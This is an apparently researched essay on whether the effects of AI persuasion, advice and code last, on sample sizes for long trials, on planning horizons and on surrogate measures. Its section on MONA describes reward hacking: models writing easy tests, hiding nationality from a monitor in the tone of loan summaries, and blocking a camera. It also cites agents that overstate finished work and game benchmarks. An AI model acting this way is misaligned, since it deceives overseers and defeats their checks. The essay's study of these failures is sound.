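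A change of opinion can also have effects that outlast it. Suppose the AI persuades the voter to support the railway tax the day before the vote. She may return to her old opinion by the following summer, but the town will still have a railway if the tax passed. If the conversation happens ten months before the vote, only about a seventh of its effect will remain when she votes.

In the same study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could detect no effect of either kind of conversation, though the charity still had the money from the first round.

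Effects on other attitudes can fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people had a five-minute chat with a bot that represented the opposing political side, while the control group talked about cats and dogs. The chat made people feel 9.75 points warmer towards the other side, but about 21% of that effect remained a week later. The paper cites an earlier study in which the effects of single conversations between human partisans had faded by three months, so rapid fading isn't unique to AI.

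*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment in which a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The difference from the control group was 0.187 both immediately afterwards and 14 days later, so the effect showed no sign of fading. But two weeks is short, and people may have remembered their first answers.

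The best-known claim of a durable effect comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In their first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured belief again after ten days and two months and found no significant change since the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original beliefs.

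These figures predate a correction. Meagan Phelan, writing for the organisation that publishes the journal *Science*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern, though the researchers said a new analysis upheld their findings. The revised archive that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 has 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Its summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Only the first experiment had a follow-up, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from at most 748 people.

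The immediate effect has better support. In *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. A single message tailored to the person reduced belief by about 10 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 13 for the full dialogue. Later effects might also appear in beliefs that a follow-up doesn't measure. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes newer experiments suggesting that one conversation may make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events.

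It isn't clear why conspiracy beliefs stay changed for two months when political opinions lose more than half of their change within one month. One possible explanation is that a conspiracy theory often depends on a few factual claims, and someone who learns they are false has no particular reason to believe them again. A voter's opinion about a tax, by contrast, depends on her values and on arguments she will keep hearing from both sides.

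### How long AI-written code survives

Researchers can follow code without surveys because software projects record every change. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which a maintainer merges if she accepts it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) examines 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, and compares code from AI agents with human code in the same projects.

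The comparison uses a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which people modify AI-written lines divided by the rate at which they modify human-written ones, among lines that nobody has changed yet. A ratio below 1 means the AI-written lines last longer. When each pull request counts equally, the ratio is 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. This contradicts industry reports that programmers soon revise or remove code written with AI.

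However, the result depends heavily on how one measures it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) counts each line once and compares each agent with human code in the same projects. Copilot's ratio is 0.65, and its interval is entirely below 1. The ratios for OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are 0.83, 0.38 and 0.93, but all three intervals include 1, so their code may last no longer than human code. Cursor's low ratio is especially uncertain because only 16 projects contain both its code and human code.

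How AI code compares with human code also depends on the length of the follow-up. Over the whole period that *Will It Survive?* covers, code from Devin, an agent that works with less human supervision, lasts about as long as human code. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that in the first week, people modify Devin's code at 1.72 times the rate of human code. The researchers chose this one-week period after seeing the data, so the difference could be due to chance. Code from more closely supervised agents shows no detectable difference from human code in the first 30 days, and it seems to last longer than human code between 30 and 90 days.

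Part of the difference may come from the kind of work agents do. People are slower to modify lines in newly created files and in test files, and supervised agents write more of both. *Will It Survive?* also finds that a file's size and recent history are better predictors of whether someone will modify its AI-written code than the code is. How long a line survives may therefore depend more on where it is than on its quality.

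Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality. Code can last because it works, because nobody uses it or because people are afraid to change it. If the date-reading patch has a security flaw, it will count as a success on this measure until somebody finds the flaw. A patch that people build on and improve every month will count as a failure.

Acceptance of AI-written code is no more reliable as a measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that gave its developers a "2x" mandate. AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

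AI-authored pull requests were as likely to be merged as others, after the researchers controlled for author, month and size. They took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, which suggests that reviewers found more to question. An evaluator who looked only at acceptance would miss this difference. The company also let AI approve more changes over time, so the survival of code that people reviewed carefully in early 2025 may be a poor guide to the survival of code accepted later.

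### Which effects fade, persist or reverse

The table gives the longest follow-ups for which there is a result.

| Field | Study | Longest follow-up | Who or what the researchers followed | What happened to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | 2,302 people, about 5% lost | Well-being was lower than the control group's at first, with no detectable difference later |
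| Regular chatbot use | *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* | 4 weeks | People who all used a chatbot | Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, for unknown reasons |
| Political opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | Participants in the first of three experiments | 36–42% remained |
| Political opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 2,782 of 4,055 people | 12.9 points fell to 1.9 |
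| Donations | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 4.5 months | People who had earlier talked about the charity | No detectable effect on a new donation |
| Feelings about political opponents | *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | 1,467 people | About 21% remained |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Costello and colleagues | 2 months | At most 748 people, about 14% lost | No detectable fading |
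| Intellectual humility | *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | 14 days | 400 people | No detectable fading |
| Code | *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | At least 90 days | Lines of merged code | AI code lasts as long as human code or longer, depending on the agent and the method |

The effects of persuasion most often fade, and the studies that found no fading followed people for two months or less. The political studies would have shown a large loss even if they had stopped that early, so the short follow-up alone doesn't explain the conspiracy result. But two months of data can't show whether those beliefs would still be different after ten months.

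None of these studies clearly shows an effect that reverses. The drop in well-being after a conversation about a personal problem disappeared but didn't turn into a benefit. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues did reverse their verdict on the assistant, but because they discovered something it had failed to tell them. An evaluator should expect a reversal mainly when users don't yet know a fact that will later come out, such as a missing feature or a security flaw.

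Other effects could be absent at first and grow later. If an assistant writes a student's code, any loss may appear only when she has to program without help. Researchers would miss this if they followed up only people whose behaviour had changed immediately, so they would need to test every student in the trial later, whatever the first results showed.

### Why waiting longer stops working

Running the same trials for longer may not solve the problem, because as an effect shrinks, the number of people needed to detect it grows much faster.

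The standardised effect d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If each group has n people, random variation gives the difference a standard error of √(2/n), in the same units. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with the usual 5% test, researchers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives

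n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

Suppose that students who receive finished code score 0.2 standard deviations lower on an end-of-term exam. A trial needs 16 / 0.04 = 400 students per group to detect this. If the difference has shrunk to 0.02 by the time they apply for jobs, the trial needs 40,000 per group. The next table shows what happens if the effect then halves every year.

| Years later | Standardised effect | People needed per group |
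|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 640,000 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 2.56 million |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 10.24 million |
| 5 | 0.000625 | 40.96 million |

Each time the effect halves, the number of people needed to detect it quadruples. Detecting the effect after five years would take about 82 million people across the two groups, more than the population of the UK.

Researchers also have to choose a trial's size at the start. The 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues had just enough people (2,782) to detect an effect of 1.9 points. If the effect halved again, a third survey would need about four times as many people, roughly 11,000, to detect it equally well. Only 4,055 people took part in the original 2025 conversations, and researchers can't add more afterward.

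Measuring people before a trial reduces the number of people it needs. If the earlier measurement has a correlation of ρ with the outcome, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts 40,000 people per group to 14,400. The correlation weakens as the follow-up gets longer, because someone's well-being today predicts their well-being next month better than their well-being in five years. At a correlation of 0.4, the trial needs 33,600 people per group, only 16% fewer than without the earlier measurement.

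People also drop out, which can bias the results of even a very large trial. Suppose 70% of one group and 69% of the other return after five years, and the extra 1% who are missing would have scored half a standard deviation below average. Their absence raises the second group's average by about 0.007 standard deviations, more than ten times the effect of 0.000625 that the researchers are looking for.

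Researchers also struggle to keep the control group from using AI in a long trial. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week (Hackenburg et al., 2026). If half of the control group starts using a similar assistant, the difference between the groups may halve, and the trial will need four times as many people to detect it. Researchers can prevent this for 20 minutes, and perhaps for a term, but hardly for five years.

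A developer with several hundred million users could assign 41 million of them to each of two versions of an assistant, but it would still have to keep the versions apart and find out how each person was doing five years later. The results would also come too late to be of much use. Luettgau and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and developers have released many newer models since. A five-year trial that began today would end in 2031, when probably nobody would still be using the assistant it tested. Developers could still learn something general from it, such as whether giving students finished code harms their learning, if newer assistants affected students in the same way.

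### Small effects on many people

An effect that researchers can't detect may still be important if it reaches enough people. Suppose 10% of people score in the clinical range on a depression test, scores follow a normal distribution, and an assistant worsens everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations. The share in the clinical range rises from 10% to about 10.35%. No individual could notice the difference, but among ten million users it means about 35,000 more people in the clinical range.

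The advice trial can't rule out an effect of this size in either direction. The estimated difference in well-being at follow-up ranged from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. If one unit on the trial's scale is roughly one standard deviation, the result is compatible with advice pushing 35,000 of every ten million users into the clinical range, or keeping about as many out of it. A developer could reasonably read the trial as good evidence against large average harms from a single conversation, but not as evidence that any harm or benefit is too small to matter.

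Even if such an effect halved every year for five years, it would move about 1,100 of the ten million users across the clinical threshold. Finding out whether they were better or worse off would take the trial of 82 million people.

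## Short horizons in planning and in training AI systems

Trials that follow people for years are too large and slow to be routine, so developers and evaluators usually count effects over a shorter period than the one they care about. The effects they leave out may be the important ones. Still, a short horizon can be a sensible response to ignorance, since engineers sometimes get better long-run results by shortening a planner's horizon.

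### How a discount factor sets the horizon

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in a series of steps and learns from the rewards it receives. The developer usually picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, its discounted total is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

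With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discount weights sum to 10, as if the agent counted ten steps in full and nothing after them. Engineers therefore treat 1 / (1 − γ) as the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ = 0.999.

The cutoff is gradual. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total comes from after the tenth step, but a reward a hundred steps away is weighted at about 1/38,000 of its size. With γ = 0.99, the same reward is weighted at more than a third of its size.

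The length of the effective horizon in days depends on what a step is. Suppose a chatbot talks once a day to the user who is thinking of leaving her job, and each conversation is a step. With γ = 0.99, its effective horizon is a little over three months, and what happens to her a year later counts less than 3% as much as what happens now. An effective horizon of ten years would require a γ of about 0.9997.

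### Why a planner can do better by looking less far ahead

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon from the planning horizon. The evaluation horizon is the period over which the results will be judged, and it is fixed by the problem. The planning horizon is how far ahead the planner looks when it chooses, and the designer can set it freely. If the planner has an exact model of the world, making the two horizons equal has no drawback except the extra computing time. Jiang and colleagues ask what happens when the planner has to estimate its model from data.

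In their problems, the world is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each action brings a reward and leads to another state with some probability. The planner has seen every action tried n times in every state. It treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and picks the plan that looks best. This plan is often one whose observed frequencies were too favourable by chance, and the further ahead the planner looks, the more such errors it builds on.

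A longer horizon also gives the planner more ways to choose the wrong policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. If γ is 0, the only policy that can be best is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies would be best under some set of probabilities. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies qualify when γ is close enough to 1. A planner with little data and many candidates tends to overfit, choosing a policy that fits chance patterns in its data.

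Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the planner can lose compared with the best possible policy. Let H be the effective planning horizon and E the effective evaluation horizon, with H no longer than E. Their bound can then be written as

loss ≤ R × (E − H) + 2R × H² × √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n ).

R is the largest reward available in one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at the planning horizon. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The term R × (E − H) is the value the planner leaves out by stopping early, and it shrinks as H grows. The rest of the bound is accumulated error from the imperfect model, which grows at least as fast as the square of H and shrinks with more data.

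The table shows the results for ten states, two actions, a maximum reward of 1, an evaluation horizon of 100 steps and δ = 0.05. For simplicity, it counts all 1,024 policies at every horizon.

| Planning horizon | Value ignored | Bound on loss, n = 10,000 | Bound on loss, n = 250,000 | Bound on loss, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90 | 95 | 91 | 91 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 180 | 76 | 63 |
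| 100 steps | 0 | 522 | 104 | 52 |

The shortest of the three horizons has the lowest bound when data are scarce, the middle one when n is 250,000, and the full hundred steps when n is a million. No planner can lose more than 100 here, so bounds above 100 are uninformative. The bound also greatly overstates how much data a planner needs.

The same pattern appeared in simulations with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size, set the evaluation factor at 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. This is probably partly because each action led at random to one of five states, so chance soon obscured the effects of any choice, and a short horizon gave up little long-run value.

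*HaM-World* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. On four tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual horizon of six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. The agent can plan only a few steps ahead and still do well because it makes a new plan after every real observation, so it soon notices a mistake. By contrast, a chatbot that advises someone to resign may never hear from her again, and she usually can't take the resignation back.

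Sometimes a planner loses nothing by using a short horizon. *How long is long enough?* (2024), which is about scheduling energy storage, defines a forecast horizon as one so long that no later event could change the best decision now. If a battery's owner knows that tomorrow evening's price will be high enough to make her sell everything, whatever happens afterwards, then next week's prices are irrelevant to what she does this morning. Similarly, if somebody is certain to rewrite the date library next year, the maintainer can compare the running times of two patches without thinking about the year after.

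When the model is accurate, the loss from planning over a short horizon depends on the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and of the links between states that limit this loss. Looking slightly further ahead can even make the result worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the second agent takes a path that is better in the medium term but ends badly.

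### When the model leaves out whole kinds of outcome

This theorem doesn't justify judging advice or code by their results in the first few months, because it assumes that the planner knows every state the world can be in and makes only sampling errors, which more data would reduce.

Suppose the maintainer's model of the patch includes states in which the library is fast, slow or rewritten, but none in which an intruder has found a flaw in it. More measurements of running time won't add the missing state. A shorter horizon won't help either, since a planner that looks one year ahead and one that looks ten years ahead will both choose the faster patch without accounting for a break-in.

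The limit on the ignored value also fails. With H = 10 and E = 100, the planner loses at most 90 because no step can bring more than R = 1. But if an unimagined outcome could be a thousand times larger than anything in the model, nobody knows R, and the loss from stopping early has no known limit.

In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) bring the result somewhat closer to real conditions. They find support for shorter horizons, especially when the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. But an agent that can't see intruders still earns less when they strike, so its data reflect their activity, whereas the data that developers collect this year contain no sign of a harm that first appears in ten years.

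The theorem therefore supports a short horizon when a planner has noisy estimates of possibilities it knows about. This reason for a short horizon differs from the reason for bracketing, which lets an evaluator set aside effects she can't compare. Jiang and colleagues shorten the planning horizon to get more long-run value, which they still measure over the full evaluation horizon.

### Rewarding each step by a judge's foresight

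When a developer trains an agent, the horizon determines how far back training credits earlier actions for a result. If the agent receives a reward at step 50, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the earlier actions that led to it more likely, including any that nobody would have approved at the time. The main alternative is for a judge to evaluate each action at the time of approval, based on how useful they expect it to be.

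Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed agents of this kind in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains the idea with a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal of his own in the world, so any concern for the future has to come from Hugh. Christiano accepts that Arthur may therefore miss actions that an optimal agent might take, whose good consequences Hugh would approve of but can't anticipate.

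In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training language models on mathematical word problems. Outcome-based feedback rewards the model for the right final answer, while process-based feedback rewards it for each sound step. A pupil whose two mistakes cancel out would get full marks for the outcome but not for the process. Farquhar and colleagues point out that rewarding each step doesn't remove the incentive to cheat if earlier steps still get credit for the final result. The model then learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, even if it gets that score by cheating.

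Their own method, MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts this flow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's credit is its immediate reward plus all the discounted rewards that follow. In MONA it is

credit = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the credit. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer understood and rated as useful.

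The method targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In the multi-step form, the high reward requires at least two actions, so a judge who looks at each action separately may see nothing wrong.

### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same supervision.

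In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but easy tests that poor code could pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on thorough tests it had never seen.

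In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance collapsed. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as anyone can without knowing nationality.

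The third setting is a game on a small grid, in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, recalculated the results from data the MONA team released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also tested horizons between these extremes. Longer horizons led to more camera-blocking, but when the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

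The researchers designed these settings to tempt the agent, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. They also had to tell the programming model that it was a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to improve. The experiments show that the effect can occur, but not how often ordinary training causes such cheating in commercial systems.

A further loan experiment is the most relevant to judging outputs by outcomes, because the overseer's approval depended on a result. A separate model, which did not learn during training, read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the overseer approved the summary if the decision was right. The cheating returned, because the agent learned to slant its summaries and the other model picked up the slant. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to decide approval. At the safe end, the overseer asks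 whether the action would help her complete the task herself. At the other end, she lets the agent finish the task in the real world and rewards it according to the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

This complicates the case for hindsight that Liang and colleagues made with their shop assistant. Ratings given after the purchase reduced misleading advice within a single conversation, which MONA can't fix because one flattering reply can win approval. Farquhar and colleagues answer that hindsight makes multi-step cheating possible. Both can be right. The assistant can't change whether a television has 8K resolution after the sale, so rewarding the outcome is fairly safe. But a chatbot that talks to a user every week for years after she resigns can influence how she looks back on that decision, so rewarding it for her verdict would also reward that influence.

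### How good the judge has to be

Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, asks whether such training could produce AI that is smarter than humans. Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this. If the overseer's approval measured exactly how well things would go from each point under the best possible policy, MONA would find that policy. If it measured how well things would go under an expert's policy, MONA would do at least as well as the expert and might do better. But MONA would probably miss strategies whose merit no overseer can see. In their example, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol baffled top players until after the game.

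Approval therefore shifts ignorance of the future to the judge. Suppose the assistant can either write a student's code or give her hints, and the judge puts the probability of lost skill at 0.4 when it is really 0.6. On the earlier figures, the judge values writing the code at 3 more than giving hints, though it is worth 1 less. The assistant will learn to write code for every student. The students' later results can't correct this, because the method keeps outcomes out of training.

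Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval might come from prediction markets or whole research projects, as long as it doesn't depend on the results of the agent's own action. The judge could therefore prepare better by, for example, reading a trial of last year's assistant. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a stronger predictor may forecast a high score regardless of how the agent gets it. Traders betting on loan results might notice the hidden nationality and simply bid the price up. There is also a slower risk. If the developer runs a new trial every year and adjusts the judge each time, the process would favour whatever makes the trials look good.

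The same difficulty arises with machine judges. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath is cautious about this result, which comes mostly from single runs of about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the run doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

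Stronger agents may also fool the judge. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mainly on experience with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models, describes systems that oversell their work and stop early while claiming to have finished. The problem is worst on tasks that are hard to check, and the post attributes it mainly to how developers grade such tasks in training. AI reviewers help, but they sometimes accept a persuasive write-up of work that nobody did, even when told to look for that kind of cheating. The post reflects one researcher's experience on harder tasks than most users set, but it is still evidence that a judge who can't check the work will reward the appearance of success.

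AI systems can also cheat when they are scored by results. *SpecBench* (2026) compares the public scores that coding agents tried to improve with private scores that measured the real aim. Cheating was common, and the gap between the scores widened as the agents took more steps to improve the public ones. Asking the agents to review their own work reduced cheating in a narrow range of cases on one of the two benchmarks and gave no consistent benefit on the other.

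| | Training on late outcomes | Training on a judge's approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Time for ten rounds of training** | Ten years, if each round waits a year for results | Days or weeks |
| **Good strategies the judge can't foresee** | The agent can learn them | The agent mostly misses them |
| **Bad strategies the judge can't detect** | The agent learns them if they raise the score | The agent has no incentive to learn those that need several steps |
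| **A mistaken belief about the future** | Results can correct it, if someone can trace them | It passes into the agent |

The choice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding approval depends mainly on how well the developer can measure the outcome. If a result arrives quickly and the agent can't tamper with it, as with a program that has to pass thorough hidden tests, rewarding the result makes sense. If the measure is unreliable and undetected cheating would do serious damage, approval is the better choice despite its drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think monitoring is enough. They present it as preparation for agents whose cheating people could no longer detect.

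### Whether competition will lengthen the horizon

Competition may force developers to train agents on longer horizons. Many of the most valuable tasks, such as running a project or building a business, take months and depend on preparation. Training an agent to earn as much as possible in 100 minutes does little to prepare it for these tasks, because earning money over a year calls for different actions. A company that trained agents on year-long results might therefore sell a much better product, and its rivals would have to do the same.

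The data might not be hard to find, since a company could run ten thousand one-year plans side by side or use records of past ones. The step from one month to two years also looks small compared with the step from one second to one month, since it multiplies the horizon by 24 rather than by about 2.6 million.

Those proportions are misleading because a developer needs chances to correct mistakes. In a year she can run 365 one-day rounds, each improving on the last, but only one round that lasts a year. She can learn more about one version of the agent by running ten thousand plans in parallel, but that doesn't give her a second attempt. Most improvement will therefore probably continue to come from deliberate design and quick tests. Year-long results are more useful for deciding whether to keep a system in service. They are also harder to cheat when used that way, since the agent hasn't been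 trained on them.

An agent can also carry out a long task without being trained on its final result. For example, a developer could reward each week's work on a year-long project by what a judge expects it to contribute. But ordinary reinforcement learning will almost always achieve a higher measured reward than MONA, because that is what it maximises. A company that competes on test scores therefore has a reason to use it even if, as in the programming experiment, the higher-scoring system does the real task worse. Customers will correct this only if they can tell the difference, and they often can't when the work is hard to check.

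Longer horizons would also let agents do more harm. Redwood Research worries that systems could learn to pursue apparent success over ever longer periods, including by tampering with evidence that people will later use to judge them. This risk is a reason for developers to agree on limits, or for regulators to impose them, but it won't restrain a company that expects its rivals to go ahead.

The pressure to train AI systems on longer-term outcomes is probably strongest for tasks that last from a few days to a year or two and have results a customer can check. It is much weaker for advice to leave a job, which plays out over ten years, because a developer who waited until 2036 to reward that advice would spend the decade competing against systems that learned from quicker results.

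## Proxy measures and forecasts of late outcomes

A developer who can't wait until 2036 to learn whether career advice was good can judge it by a proxy measure, which is an early, observable quantity used in place of the outcome someone cares about. Doctors judge cancer drugs by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes years to observe. Education officials judge smaller classes by test scores, because the pupils won't have careers for a decade.

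A proxy is valid if the output affects the late outcome only through the proxy, and if the link between the proxy and the outcome stays the same. Suppose a university wants to know whether an assistant that writes students' code makes them less likely to work as programmers five years later. Its proxy is an exam taken without the assistant. The exam will mislead the university if the assistant also changes something that exams don't measure, such as whether students make useful friends while working on exercises together. It will also mislead if employers used to hire people with high marks and now hire people who are good at directing AI systems.

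### Combining several early measures

Statisticians call a proxy of this kind a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one estimate. Their method needs two groups of people. In a recent experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and how each person did early on, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. In an older group, they know people's early results and late outcomes, but not who was treated. They then take three steps:

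1. In the older group, they fit an equation that predicts the late outcome from the early results and from people's background.
2. They use the equation to predict a late outcome for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. They subtract the average index of the untreated people from that of the treated people.

Suppose that among earlier students, each extra exam mark went with a 0.5-point higher chance of a programming job, and each extra exercise finished went with a 0.2-point higher chance. In a new trial, students whose assistant writes their code score 4 marks lower but finish 5 more exercises. The estimated effect on their chance of a programming job is

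0.5 × (−4) + 0.2 × 5 = −1 percentage point.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the method's main attraction, which is that nobody has to decide by intuition how many finished exercises make up for a lost mark.

The estimate is correct if the experiment assigned people at random (or as good as at random) and the proxies are valid. Athey and colleagues give two conditions for validity. Surrogacy holds if people with the same background and early results have the same distribution of late outcomes whether or not they received the treatment. Comparability holds if such people have the same distribution of late outcomes in the experimental and observational samples.

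Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years of follow-up, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points and average earnings by $249 a quarter. Athey and colleagues fitted their equation to 13,725 people at three other sites, then tried to predict the nine-year Riverside results from the first few quarters of data there. The table compares their index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

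| Quarters of early data | Employment, naive | Employment, index | Earnings, naive | Earnings, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | $354 | $249 |
| **True nine-year effect** | **6.4 points** | **6.4 points** | **$249** | **$249** |

With a year and a half of data, the index estimated the programme's effect on employment almost exactly. The naive estimate was nearly double the true effect because the benefit was large at first and then shrank. With only one quarter of data, the index was far too low.

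The test was slightly easier than it looks because the late outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of what the index had to predict. The researchers also had data on the late outcome, so they could check the assumptions. Surrogacy held well enough after six quarters. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less than similar people elsewhere, but this had little effect on the estimate because a constant difference between places applies to both treated and untreated people and cancels out when they are compared.

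Athey and colleagues calculate that, without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are consistent with the programme's effect on employment being anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Almost all of the method's precision comes from this assumption, which the early data can't test.

### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and killed patients

A well-known failure of a proxy comes from medicine. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors therefore gave many of them drugs that suppress such beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats had already decreased on a drug, so the proxy had improved in all of them.

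Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs in 1989 and published these figures in 1991.

Irregular beats predict death in untreated patients, partly because both come from a damaged heart. Suppressing the beats doesn't repair the heart, and the drugs could set off fatal rhythms, an effect that a count of irregular beats didn't capture. A surrogate index built from the records of untreated patients would have wrongly predicted that the drugs prevented deaths, and adding more records would have made that prediction more precise without correcting it.

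A chatbot can cause the same kind of error. When people decide by themselves to leave a job, their confidence may be a sign that they have thought the decision through. If a chatbot makes a user confident by agreeing with her, she may feel sure even though she has not thought it through. An evaluator who had observed that other people who felt sure rarely regretted resigning would then approve the chatbot's advice for the wrong reason.

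### How often early results mislead

Online companies often face this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm later. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

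The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of more advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

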